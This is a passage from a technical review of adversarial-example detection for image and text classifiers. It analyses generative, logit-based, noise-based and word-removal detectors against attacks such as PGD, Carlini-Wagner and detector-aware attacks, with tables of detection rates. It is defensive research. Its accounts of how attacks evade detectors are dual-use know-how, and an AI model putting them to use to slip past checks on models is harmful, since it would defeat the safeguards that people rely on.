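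- The KL divergence is below $\epsilon$ in both directions.
- For more than a third of inputs, the model is correct with a confidence of at least $1 - \delta$, but a change no larger than $\Delta$ makes it equally confident in a wrong class.
- The change doesn't alter the true class.
- The altered input's density under the model is at least the median, so a detector that flags low densities accepts it.

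The proof's example has two equally common classes and works with $d = 200$ dimensions and $\Delta = 0.1$. Nearly all of class A lies between 1 and 1.1 units from the origin, and nearly all of class B lies between 2 and 3 units from it. The inner ball, within 1 unit of the origin, contains 0.0004 of class A and 0.000004 of class B. An input in the inner ball therefore belongs to class A with probability 0.99.

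The model describes class B perfectly. Its only mistake is to spread class A evenly through the whole ball of radius 1.1. In 200 dimensions, the inner ball takes up $1.1^{-200}$ of that volume, about one part in 190 million. The model's density for class A is therefore about 76,000 times too low in the inner ball, and the model assigns inputs there to class B with probability 0.999.

This mistake barely affects the KL divergence, which is about 0.002 nats in one direction and 0.0002 in the other, because the inner ball contains only about one input in 5,000. But nearly half of all inputs, those of class A in the thin shell, are within 0.1 of the inner ball. An adversary can move any of them inwards and make the model confidently wrong. The model's density rises about 760-fold on the way, so marginal detection fails. Logit detection fails as well, because class B is far denser in the inner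 ball than in its usual region.

The same construction works for other tolerances if the share of class A in the inner ball, $\lambda$, satisfies

$$\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)^2 \frac{1}{(1+\Delta)^d} < \lambda < \frac{\epsilon}{d \log(1+\Delta)}$$

The lower limit ensures that the model is confidently wrong in the inner ball, and the upper limit keeps the divergence small. As $d$ grows, the lower limit shrinks exponentially and the upper one only in proportion to $1/d$, so in high enough dimensions some $\lambda$ always satisfies both. This happens because, in high dimensions, a thin layer around a small region can have far more volume than the region itself, so most of the data can be close to a region that holds almost none of it.

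The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that photographs are arranged like this. It also covers only detectors that flag low-density inputs. In the example, the inner ball is the densest region under the model, so a rule that also flagged the densest 0.02 percent of inputs would catch all these adversarial examples.

Requiring a good model to be accurate everywhere, not just on average, would also avoid the problem. If the model's log-density had been within 1 nat of the truth everywhere for both classes, its log-odds in the inner ball would have been wrong by at most 2 nats. The true log-odds there are about 4.6 in favour of class A, so the model would still have favoured class A. But test data can't verify this accuracy, because so few test inputs would fall in the inner ball. A good average likelihood is therefore no evidence of the accuracy that Li and colleagues'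 argument needs.

### From MNIST to CIFAR-10

Fetaya and colleagues also tested trained versions of Glow with a separate Gaussian for each class. One version put extra weight on classification, and the other, the "split" model, also confined the class information to a few of the network's internal variables. Both were about 99 percent accurate on MNIST and 83 to 84 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. The detector flagged inputs with a low $p(x)$. Using a single threshold on the logits instead would have given almost the same results, since the two statistics are nearly equal.

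The attacks were the Carlini-Wagner attack and the boundary attack, which uses the classifier's decisions rather than its gradients. They could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped the detector, first for the reweighted model and then for the split model.

| Test | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary attack |
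|---|---|---|
| MNIST, detector-unaware | 0%, 1% | 43%, 36% |
| MNIST, detector-aware | 17%, 14% | 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, detector-unaware | 0%, 0% | 67%, 72% |
| CIFAR-10, detector-aware | 6%, 3% | 100%, 100% |

The detector did well against the Carlini-Wagner attack on both datasets. But the boundary attack defeated it completely on CIFAR-10, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21 percent of clean images. On MNIST, the detector-aware boundary attack never succeeded, but an adversary who knows about the detector can still use the detector-unaware attack. The worst-case attack success rate is therefore at least 43 percent for the first model and 36 percent for the second.

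To explain the difference between the two collections, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped partway between the two images, as the argument for detection requires. The blends stayed above the detection threshold all the way from one image to the other in only 0.5 percent of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, they did so for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real images. The preference for simple images may partly explain this, because averaging two photographs tends to reduce contrast and detail.

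A CIFAR-10 model with 84 percent accuracy may not be the good generative model that the argument requires. Fetaya and colleagues therefore built a dataset that is easy to classify but hard to model, by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy stayed at 98 percent, but the likelihood worsened from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension, and the detector again rated the blends as no less normal than real images. Good classification was therefore not enough to make the likelihood useful for detection. The researchers attribute the failure to the large amount of variation in the images that is unrelated to the class. MNIST has little of this variation because most pixels are predictable once the digit is known, whereas a photograph of a cat can have almost any pose and background.

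## Detection experiments with the logits of ordinary classifiers

A detector that reads the logits of an ordinary classifier needs no generative model of photographs, because the classifier already computes those logits. The logits consist of the log-odds, which training fits to the data, and a common offset, which cross-entropy does not constrain. If an experiment finds that logits reveal adversarial examples, we need to know which part the detector used. Only success based on the offset would suggest that raw logits carry information about the input that the class probabilities lose, because the probabilities already contain the log-odds.

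### Two early detectors that read something else

Two detectors from 2017 used quantities close to the logits, but not the logits themselves. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined a density estimate with a measure of uncertainty. For an input $x$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$, their density is

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_{\hat{y}}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

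where $X_{\hat{y}}$ contains the training images of the predicted class, $\phi(x)$ is the list of features in the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. An input scores low if few training images of its predicted class have similar features.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes this calculation as using logits, but Feinman and colleagues define it on the features, one step earlier. The difference matters because if a network turns 128 features into ten logits, the features can change in at least 118 independent directions without changing any logit, and all of those changes affect the density. The density is also more like a generative class score than a discriminative logit, since it estimates (up to a constant) how common such features are within the predicted class. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma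 later did something similar with VGG16 features and a more elaborate density model.

The uncertainty measure relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Networks normally use dropout only during training, but Feinman and colleagues kept it on, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured the variance of the predictions. If half of the passes give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, the variance summed over the classes is 0.5. If every pass gives both classes a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero.

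Whether an attack raised or lowered this uncertainty depended on when the attack stopped. Feinman and colleagues used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random starting point. One version stopped as soon as the network changed its label, and the other continued well past it. On CIFAR-10, the first version raised the uncertainty of 83 percent of images. The second raised it for only 4 percent, probably because an image deep inside the wrong class's region gets the same wrong label whichever units are off. A detector that flags high uncertainty would therefore rate most of the second version's adversarial examples as safer than the originals. The density fell more consistently, for 76 percent of images under the first version and 99 percent under the second.

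The combined detector, which was trained on adversarial examples to weigh the two statistics, had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 against FGSM to 0.95 against the longer version of BIM. The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the detector. Roth and colleagues report that when Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout defence with attacks that were designed to evade it, it caught only 2 percent of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

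Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, also kept dropout on, but averaged the class probabilities over ten passes and computed the entropy of the average, $-\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$. Both cat-and-dog cases above have an entropy of 0.69, so this measure doesn't distinguish disagreement between passes from indecision within each pass. It depends only on the class probabilities, so the common offset can't affect it.

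On MNIST, FGSM made an ordinary network confidently wrong, whereas the dropout networks were wrong but uncertain. Li and Gal also altered other digits step by step to make the networks classify them as 0. When a dropout network became confident in the 0, the altered image looked much like a zero. Yingzhen Li later wanted the same behaviour from generative classifiers, which should accept a new label only when the image resembles the new class, but in this experiment it came from the class probabilities of a discriminative network. However, the networks were small, MNIST is easy, and Li and Gal compared entropies rather than detection rates and called their results initial.

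### Lower logits on MNIST, higher logits on ImageNet

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) used raw logits. They argued that the softmax loses useful information by discarding the logits' absolute values. To test this, they trained a network on MNIST to 99.65 percent accuracy and compared its logits on correctly classified digits with those on several kinds of misclassified image.

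Correctly classified digits had a higher average logit than any other group. Their largest logit was also higher, averaging 16.5, compared with 10.8 for BIM examples, 8.8 for FGSM examples and 3.4 for examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The DeepFool figure is unsurprising, because an image that has barely crossed a boundary has two nearly equal top logits. The lower average logit in the other groups is more interesting, because log-odds alone can't produce it.

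Aigrain and Detyniecki then trained a small neural network to predict from the logits whether the classifier was right. They compared this network with a threshold on the top class probability, using an MNIST classifier and a larger CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives the AUROC for each attack.

| Attack | MNIST, top probability | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, top probability | CIFAR-10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
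| BIM | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| FGSM | 0.856 | 0.979 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

The logit detector did better in five of the six comparisons, and its advantage over the top probability was very large for BIM on CIFAR-10. But the top probability's AUROC of 0.144 there means that the classifier was usually more confident about BIM examples than about clean images, so a detector that flagged unusually high confidence would score 0.856. The top probability therefore retained much of the information that the softmax was supposed to have destroyed.

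Some of the information in the logits survives in the softmax probabilities but is hard to see there. With two classes, top probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 look identical on a plot, but their log-odds are about 9.2 and 13.8. A fair way to test whether the absolute values of the logits help is to train the same detector on $\log p(y \mid x)$, which preserves every log-odds but removes the offset shared by all the logits. Aigrain and Detyniecki didn't include this comparison, so their results don't show how much the offset contributed.

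The detector also had the advantage of training on 700 examples from each attack and each kind of unfamiliar image in the test. Even so, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it caught only about 44 percent of FGSM examples and 28 percent of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10. Aigrain and Detyniecki acknowledge that the need for adversarial training data is one of the method's main drawbacks. They did not test the method against an attacker who knew about the detector.

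Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) found the opposite shift in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*. They ran PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with $\epsilon$ at 16 brightness steps out of 255, and plotted the average logit before and after the attack. PGD raised it in most cases.

### Why the shift can go either way

Aigrain and Detyniecki suggested that an attack lowers the logits because lowering the other classes' logits is easier than raising the target class's. But PGD did not lower the average on ImageNet, so this explanation does not seem to hold for attacks in general.

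The attacks' objectives don't favor raising or lowering the average logit. If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat the logits (10, 0, 0), where the first class is "cat", an attack might change them to (0, 10, 0), (−5, 5, −5) or (5, 15, 5). All three have the same class probabilities and cross-entropy loss, but their average logits are 3.3, −1.7 and 8.3. BIM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, so they don't target any particular average. The Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't either, because it uses differences between logits.

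A change in the average logit is therefore a side effect of the attack. In a network with a linear last layer, an attack that changes the features by $\Delta\phi$ changes the average logit by $\bar{w} \cdot \Delta\phi$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the class weight vectors. The feature change $\Delta\phi$ depends on the attack, the network and the image, but training alone determines $\bar{w}$.

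The optimiser matters here. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained their MNIST network with RMSprop, which, like Adam, lets $\bar{w}$ drift. With plain gradient descent, there would have been little to measure. Li, Xie and colleagues used ready-made PyTorch networks, probably trained with SGD, momentum and weight decay. If so, the average logits should have been close to zero before and after the attack, and the shift in their histogram would be consistent but tiny.

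These two experiments don't show whether the level of the logits depends on the attack, the model or the dataset. BIM and PGD are nearly the same algorithm, so the type of attack is unlikely to explain the opposite signs on its own. But the experiments also differ in their images, architectures and number of classes, and perhaps in the strength of the attack. A better experiment, which neither paper includes, would be to train several networks on the same images with different optimisers and run one attack on all of them.

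Feinman and colleagues' BIM experiment shows that an attack's settings, in this case its stopping rule, can matter even when the network and images stay the same. That result concerns dropout uncertainty, but any detector that assumes a fixed direction of change could have the same problem. A designer who wants to use the level of the logits therefore has to test the network in question on adversarial examples as well as clean data to find out which way the level moves.

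### The traces of particular attacks

Li, Xie and colleagues focused more on the pattern across all 1,000 logits than on the average. They trained a second network, with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, to take only the logits of a clean or altered image and output corrected ones.

PGD reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, from 76.1 percent to zero, and the correction restored it to 72.4 percent. The correction also lowered accuracy on clean images to 73.9 percent, because the second network sometimes changed predictions that were already right. The logits of an altered image therefore contain a lot of information about its original class.

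With another classifier, DenseNet-121, the correction gave suspiciously high accuracy on PGD images. It reached 88.3 percent, compared with 74.5 percent on clean images without the correction. Li, Xie and colleagues compare this to "label leaking", a known effect in which altered images reveal their correct labels. PGD uses the correct label to decide which way to change an image, so the altered logits could contain a trace of that label even when the classifier had got the clean image wrong. The second network may therefore have relied partly on information the attack added to the logits, rather than on information the classifier had extracted from the original photograph.

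Tests on attacks that the correction network had not seen support this view. The table shows the share of 1,000 ResNet-50 images that the correction restored to the right class, by the attack that supplied its training examples.

| Attack in the test | Trained on PGD | Trained on DeepFool | Trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepFool | 54.5% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
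| Carlini-Wagner | 10.3% | 19.2% | 66.8% |

The classifier and the images are the same throughout, so these differences come from the attacks. A correction network trained on DeepFool examples did not help against PGD. The version trained on Carlini-Wagner examples transferred well to DeepFool, but it also gave wrong labels to 17 percent of the clean images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

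Li, Xie and colleagues also measured which logits most influenced the correction. The same few classes kept appearing, whatever the image showed. In most cases, the logit for "manhole cover" did the most to lower the output scores of the other classes. Reading that logit as the amount of manhole cover in the picture would be badly misleading, but it is useful here because PGD tends to disturb it in a recognisable way.

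None of this requires the offset to mean anything, because any change an attack makes to the manhole-cover logit relative to the other 999 shows up in the log-odds. The experiment measured restored accuracy, not a detection rate, and Li, Xie and colleagues left open whether some attack could evade the correction.

### Log-odds under noise

Roth and colleagues built a detector that uses only log-odds. It adds random noise to the input and measures how the log-odds change. With noise added, the network should still classify a normal photograph of a dog as a dog, perhaps with slightly less confidence. If the image is instead a photograph of a cat that was altered to be classified as a dog, the noise tends to undo some of the alteration, so the log-odds move back towards "cat".

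Let $y$ be the predicted class, $k$ any other class and $\eta$ the noise. The change in the log-odds in favour of $k$ is

$$g_{y,k}(x, \eta) = \big[z_k(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[z_k(x) - z_y(x)\big]$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the same change can be normal for one pair and suspicious for another. Roth and colleagues therefore standardise it. Over clean training images of class $y$ and many samples of noise, they compute the mean $\mu_{y,k}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,k}$ of the change. The test statistic for a new input is the average over noise samples:

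$$\bar{g}_{y,k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\frac{g_{y,k}(x, \eta) - \mu_{y,k}}{\sigma_{y,k}}\right]$$

The detector flags the input if $\bar{g}_{y,k}(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{y,k}$ for any class $k$.

For example, suppose that the "dog" logit exceeds the "cat" logit by 6 on the original input and by an average of 4 with noise added, a change of 2 in favour of "cat". If clean dog photographs have a mean change of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the statistic is (2 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 3.2. With a threshold of 2, the detector flags the image, and "cat" becomes the natural guess for its true class.

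With ten classes there are 90 such thresholds. Roth and colleagues chose the ones that gave the highest detection rate on a held-out set of clean and adversarial images while keeping the false-positive rate below 1 percent, or below 5 percent in some tests. They describe the test as completely "attack agnostic", which slightly overstates its independence, since they used adversarial examples to set the thresholds. They drew 256 noisy copies of each image for every type and strength of noise and took a majority vote, although a single well-chosen type of noise worked nearly as well.

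The common offset cancels within each pair of brackets in this statistic, so the detector avoids the main ambiguity of raw logits. The detector is not evidence that individual discriminative logits mean anything, because it never uses one on its own.

### Why noise moves the log-odds back

Roth and colleagues start their explanation in the feature space, where the most efficient attack moves the features along the difference between two class weight vectors. An adversary can change only pixels, but following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels approximates this movement. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial changes moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size, and much more of the movement was along that weight difference.

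They also tested the simpler explanation that adversarial examples lie unusually close to a class boundary, so that any disturbance is more likely to push them back across it. The adversarial examples were actually slightly further away, with an average Euclidean distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37, compared with 0.27 for the natural images.

Adversarial examples had distinctive surroundings. An adversarial example was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset. When Roth and colleagues added random noise to adversarial examples, the average probability of the original class rose. They describe the adversarial region as a cone that extends a long way in the direction of the attack but is narrow in most others, with the original class around it. On average, the noise didn't make the original class the most probable one, so adding noise alone doesn't correct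 the prediction.

This describes the networks they tested, and they don't explain why networks have this geometry. The fixed meaning of the log-odds also guarantees only so much here, because training ties the log-odds to the data only for inputs that the data distribution produces. A noisy copy of an adversarial example isn't one of those inputs, so two networks could agree on every clean photograph and still react differently to the noise.

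### Results of the noise test

The detection rates were very high against attacks that ignored the detector.

| Test | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| PGD, five ImageNet networks | 0.3–1.9% | 99.6–99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | 4.8% | 91.6% |
| Detector-aware, CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% |

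An additional classifier trained on the statistics could also correct the network's labels. This raised the WideResNet's accuracy on PGD images from 2.6 to 92.7 percent and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images.

In the last row, Roth and colleagues designed the adversarial examples with knowledge of the noise. The share that went undetected rose from about 1 percent to 29 percent, even with a much higher false-positive rate, and accuracy after correction dropped to 56 percent. An adversarially trained WideResNet with no detector had 55 percent accuracy under ordinary PGD.

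Later evaluations by others were much less favourable. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) reduced the detection rate on CIFAR-10 to practically zero. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) found in *Beware the Black-Box* that the defence gave only a limited improvement even against adversaries who couldn't see the network's weights.

The noise test used the best-defined quantities of any detector here, since log-odds have a probabilistic interpretation that the data determine. It also had a plausible geometric explanation and near-perfect results on two datasets, but it failed once an adversary took it into account. Even when a statistic has a clear meaning on ordinary inputs, an adversary can still search for an unusual input on which it looks normal.

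### Removing words from a text

The same approach works for text, where the disturbance is the removal of a word. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, studied attacks that replace a few words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its mind. They replace each word $i$ in turn with a marker for an unknown word and compute

$$\text{WDR}_i = z_{\hat{y}}(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{k \neq \hat{y}} z_k(x_{\setminus i})$$

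Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $\hat{y}$ is the class predicted for the full text. WDR, short for word-level differential reaction, is how far the logit of $\hat{y}$ exceeds the highest other logit after word $i$ is removed. A negative value means that removing the word flips the prediction. Like the noise test, WDR uses only log-odds.

One example is a scathing film review containing the phrase "the worst trash I have ever seen". The classifier rated it negative with a lead of 6.89, and removing "worst" still left a lead of 3.43. The altered version replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the classifier rated it positive with a lead of 4.02. Removing "tough" changed that lead to −3.64, and removing "silly" changed it to −2.75. The positive rating depended on a few words, whereas many words supported the negative rating of the original.

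The detector is a set of small decision trees that takes the sorted list of these values as input. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 film reviews, half of them adversarial examples made by one attack on one classifier. In a typical run it caught 95.2 percent of the adversarial reviews at a false-positive rate of 10.5 percent. A stricter threshold raised the detection rate to 98.4 percent and the false-positive rate to 17.7 percent. Both false-positive rates are well above the 5 percent common in image experiments.

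The detector transferred much better between attacks than the logit-correcting network did. It caught 97 percent of adversarial film reviews from TextFooler and 96 percent from BAE, though it was trained on neither attack. It also carried over to other classifiers and to news articles. It beat a detector based on word frequencies in 22 of 28 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack.

The detector did worst on a collection of very short reviews. In one of those tests it caught 82 percent of the adversarial texts, but its overall score implies that it also flagged roughly four in ten of the clean ones. A single word often legitimately determines how a short sentence is classified. If "dull" is the only word in a film review that expresses an opinion, removing it removes the evidence, so the log-odds should change. It is a mistake to treat that sensitivity as a sign of tampering.

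The method also has to run the classifier once per word, so long texts take a lot of computation. All of these tests were detector-unaware, and Mosca and colleagues named detector-aware tests as a priority for future work.

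## Detection experiments with the deep Bayes classifier

The deep Bayes classifier's class scores estimate $\log p(x, y)$, so training ties their offset to the data. Detectors that read ordinary logits could not rely on such an offset. If the level of a well-defined score can expose adversarial examples, Li and colleagues' experiments with this classifier should show it.

The earliest experiment, in Li's 2018 version of the paper, used the reconstruction method to protect an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST. The average distance between a digit and its reconstruction was 2.95 for clean digits, 4.93 for DeepFool examples and 5.00 for Carlini-Wagner examples. The results looked very promising, with the detector catching about 97.5 percent of both kinds of adversarial example. But the threshold was the average distance for clean digits, so the detector would also reject about half of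 all clean digits. If the distances follow bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a threshold that flags only 5 percent of clean digits would catch roughly 70 percent of the adversarial ones.

### Seven models and three datasets

For the 2019 version, Li and colleagues built seven classifiers that connect an image $x$, a label $y$ and a latent vector $z$ in different ways. The first letter of each classifier's name is G for generative or D for discriminative. The second is F (fully connected) if the image and the label are linked both directly and through the latent vector, or B (bottleneck) if they are linked only through the latent vector. The last letter is the variable that the model starts from.

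| Model | How it factorises | Density over images? |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid y, z)$ | Yes |
| GFY | $p(y)\,p(z \mid y)\,p(x \mid y, z)$ | Yes |
| GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid z)$ | Yes |
| GBY | $p(y)\,p(z \mid y)\,p(x \mid z)$ | Yes |
| DFZ | $p(z)\,p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid x, z)$ | Yes |
| DFX | $p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$ | No |
| DBX | $p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid z)$ | No |

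DFX and DBX take the image as given, so marginal and logit detection don't apply to them. DFZ is a hybrid that models images but uses a separate network to predict the label from the image. An ordinary network with dropout was a baseline.

The experiments used MNIST, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and frogs, with 2,000 test images), and the full CIFAR-10 task. The subset had only two classes because GFZ and GFY classified less than half of the images correctly on all ten. Even on the subset, the four generative classifiers reached only 89 to 92 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 95 to 97 percent for the other classifiers. For the full task, the models were fitted to VGG16 features, which brought clean accuracy to between 88 and 93.5 percent.

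Every threshold corresponded to a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The attacks in the main tests were white-box but detector-unaware.

### Digits

On MNIST, marginal and logit detection both worked well against large alterations. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, logit detection caught at least 99.9 percent of successful FGSM examples on all four generative classifiers, and 91 to 99 percent of successful PGD examples. At 0.4 and above, it caught nearly all of both. Li and colleagues call this "reasonable", since alterations that large are plainly visible.

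Smaller alterations got through more often. The table shows GBZ, the most robust of the seven models, under PGD. The last column multiplies the share of images that the classifier got wrong by the share of those that logit detection missed, which gives the share of all altered images that end up mislabelled and accepted. (It's approximate, because the classifier gets a few images wrong even before anyone alters them.)

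| $\epsilon$ | Accuracy | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.1% | 52.2% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 91.5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 19.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The system is weakest at 0.2, where the change to the image is large enough to fool the classifier but often too small to look abnormal. An adversary who may change pixels by up to 0.3 can also change them by 0.2, so the 91.5 percent detection rate at 0.3 overstates the protection. Li and colleagues infer that these attacks "cannot fool the generative classifiers without being detected" because detection approaches 100 percent as accuracy approaches zero. Their conclusion holds for the largest changes but not for intermediate ones.

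The successful detections show that the model's density falls when an image stops looking like a digit. They are much weaker evidence that the score measures how well an image matches its predicted class, because marginal detection, which ignores the class, did nearly as well (84 to 98 percent against PGD at 0.3). MNIST digits have blank backgrounds, so an attack that shifts pixels all over the image probably leaves a grey speckle that no training image contains. The density can fall because of that speckle even if the model hasn't learned what a 4 or a 9 looks like.

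The hybrid DFZ supports the same conclusion. PGD at 0.3 reduced its accuracy to zero, yet logit detection caught 94.5 percent of the adversarial examples. So a model can be very easy to fool and still have the useful density that the detector relies on.

Li and colleagues also tested adversarial examples designed for one model on another. Logit detection on the four generative classifiers caught 99.6 to 100 percent of the PGD examples designed for DFX, but 89 to 99 percent of those designed for generative classifiers. One plausible reason is that an attack on a generative classifier has to raise the image's density under a wrong class, which tends to make the image more normal by the detector's standard, while an attack on DFX has no such side effect. If this is right, using the same model for classification and detection has a disadvantage as well as the advantage that Li and colleagues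 claim.

The Carlini-Wagner attack was much harder to detect. At one setting, logit detection caught only 22 to 34 percent of the successful examples on the four generative classifiers. GBZ still classified 81.5 percent of the altered digits correctly, but GFZ's accuracy fell to 28.6 percent, so 53 percent of all altered digits fooled GFZ and passed its detector.

Li and colleagues say in their defence that these digits are ambiguous, and their argument doesn't apply to ambiguous inputs. Many of the altered 4s resemble 9s, and many of the altered 1s resemble 7s or very thin 3s. The pictures in the paper support this for a number of digits. But the paper only shows examples and doesn't count how people label them, so nobody knows how much of the 53 percent this ambiguity accounts for.

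### Aeroplanes and frogs

On the CIFAR subset, marginal and logit detection mostly failed. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, a visible change of about 25 brightness steps out of 255, logit detection caught 8 to 17 percent of the successful PGD examples. Flagging images at random would catch 5 percent. GFZ did worst, mislabelling and accepting 72 percent of all altered images. GBZ did so for 27 percent, mainly because it was harder to fool. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the detection rate for PGD examples was still only 33 to 44 percent.

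Some detection rates fell below 5 percent. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, GFZ's logit detector caught at most 4.6 percent of the altered photographs at the three weakest settings. If anything, it was less likely to flag these photographs as abnormal than unaltered ones.

Li and colleagues blame the squared-error likelihood. Their explanation is reasonable, and it would mean that the model's density approximated the true one poorly. The score was still an estimate of $\log p(x, y)$ under the model, as on MNIST, so a well-defined meaning was not enough for detection. A better pixel model might not have been enough either, because Fetaya and colleagues found the same split between digits and photographs with Glow, whose likelihoods don't depend on squared error or on a sampled estimate.

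### Divergence detection

Divergence detection needs only class probabilities. Li and colleagues conclude that it "works well for all classifiers". The table gives the detection rates against PGD.

| Model | MNIST, $\epsilon$ = 0.2 | MNIST, $\epsilon$ = 0.3 | CIFAR subset, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 92.1% | 90.9% | 44.0% |
| GBZ | 91.5% | 91.5% | 37.1% |
| GFY | 92.5% | 90.7% | 39.6% |
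| GBY | 92.1% | 91.6% | 39.1% |
| DFZ | 89.8% | 12.1% | 99.7% |
| DFX | 89.8% | 13.3% | 100.0% |
| DBX | 94.0% | 94.1% | 78.7% |
| Dropout network | 92.1% | 88.7% | 68.4% |

The conclusion holds for smaller changes to MNIST digits, where all eight models detected around 90 percent or more. When the size of the change reached 0.3, the detection rates of DFX and DFZ fell sharply, and at 0.4 the dropout network's rate fell to 20.4 percent. Perhaps the stronger attack made these networks about as confident in the wrong label as they normally are in the right one, so their class probabilities looked ordinary. On the CIFAR subset the order reversed, and the four models without a generative classifier's structure all had higher detection rates than the four with it.

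DFX rejected every altered image in the subset but classified none of them correctly, so its perfect detection rate somewhat overstates its performance.

The comparison between DBX and the generative models matters most for whether logits mean anything. DBX has no density over images, yet at an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 on MNIST its divergence detector caught more PGD examples than GBZ's did. This detector uses only log-odds, and part of what it detects is specific to particular attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, as Li and colleagues configured it, leaves the two most probable classes almost level, so the classifier's confidence is unusually low. On MNIST the detector caught most of these examples with every classifier. Li and colleagues write that the rates were all above 95 percent, but their full results range from 85 to 100 percent, and GBZ's rate never exceeded 92 percent.

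### Scores over VGG features

Li and colleagues then replaced the pixels with features from either VGG16's ninth convolutional layer or a later, fully connected layer. The generative classifiers became much more accurate, and logit detection improved greatly. With features from the ninth convolutional layer, it caught about 95 to 97 percent of successful PGD examples at an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, while the pixel-based models on the CIFAR subset had caught 6 to 17 percent. The comparison is rough because the two tasks have different numbers of classes, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

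The same calculation of undetected errors shows that the weakness remains in the PGD results for GBZ with features from the ninth convolutional layer.

| $\epsilon$ | Accuracy | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.1% | 20.1% | 31% |
| 0.02 | 38.3% | 60.3% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 24.2% | 96.8% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 98.3% | 2% |

The most errors went undetected at an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, a change of less than three brightness steps that few people would notice in a photograph. Some of the 31 percent are ordinary mistakes, since the classifier isn't perfect on clean photographs. VGG16 on its own had 18.8 percent accuracy at 0.01, so the generative classifier still helped a good deal.

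FGSM, the weaker attack, was also harder to detect here. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, it left GBZ with 58.5 percent accuracy, but logit detection caught only 31.7 percent of the successful examples, so 28 percent of altered images fooled the classifier and escaped detection. For PGD at the same $\epsilon$, the figure was 2 percent. Stronger attacks probably move the features further than necessary, and the excess shows up in the density over features.

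Li and colleagues use perceptual similarity to explain why features work so much better than pixels. Squared distance between pixels is a poor guide to whether two photographs look alike, whereas squared distance between the features of a well-trained network agrees quite well with people's judgements. They admit that the agreement isn't perfect and that an adversary might find an image whose features are also close to the wrong class. A simpler explanation may be enough. Adversarial changes are tiny in pixels, but Roth and colleagues found that they move a network's features much further than random noise of about the same size does. A density over features is therefore applied after the discriminative network has already amplified the change.

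Other work supports the importance of features. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) tested several statistics on FGSM examples and found that scores based on a classifier's logits couldn't reliably detect them, while density models fitted to the classifier's features could. The logits did reliably identify the classifier's ordinary test-set mistakes, so their failure was specific to inputs of a different kind. PixelCNN, a density model of the images themselves, gave almost the same distribution of likelihoods to correctly and incorrectly classified test images.

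This is good evidence for putting a density on top of a discriminative network. It's weaker evidence for the original contrast between the two kinds of classifier, because the improved score depends on features that a discriminative classifier learned.

### When the attack takes the detector into account

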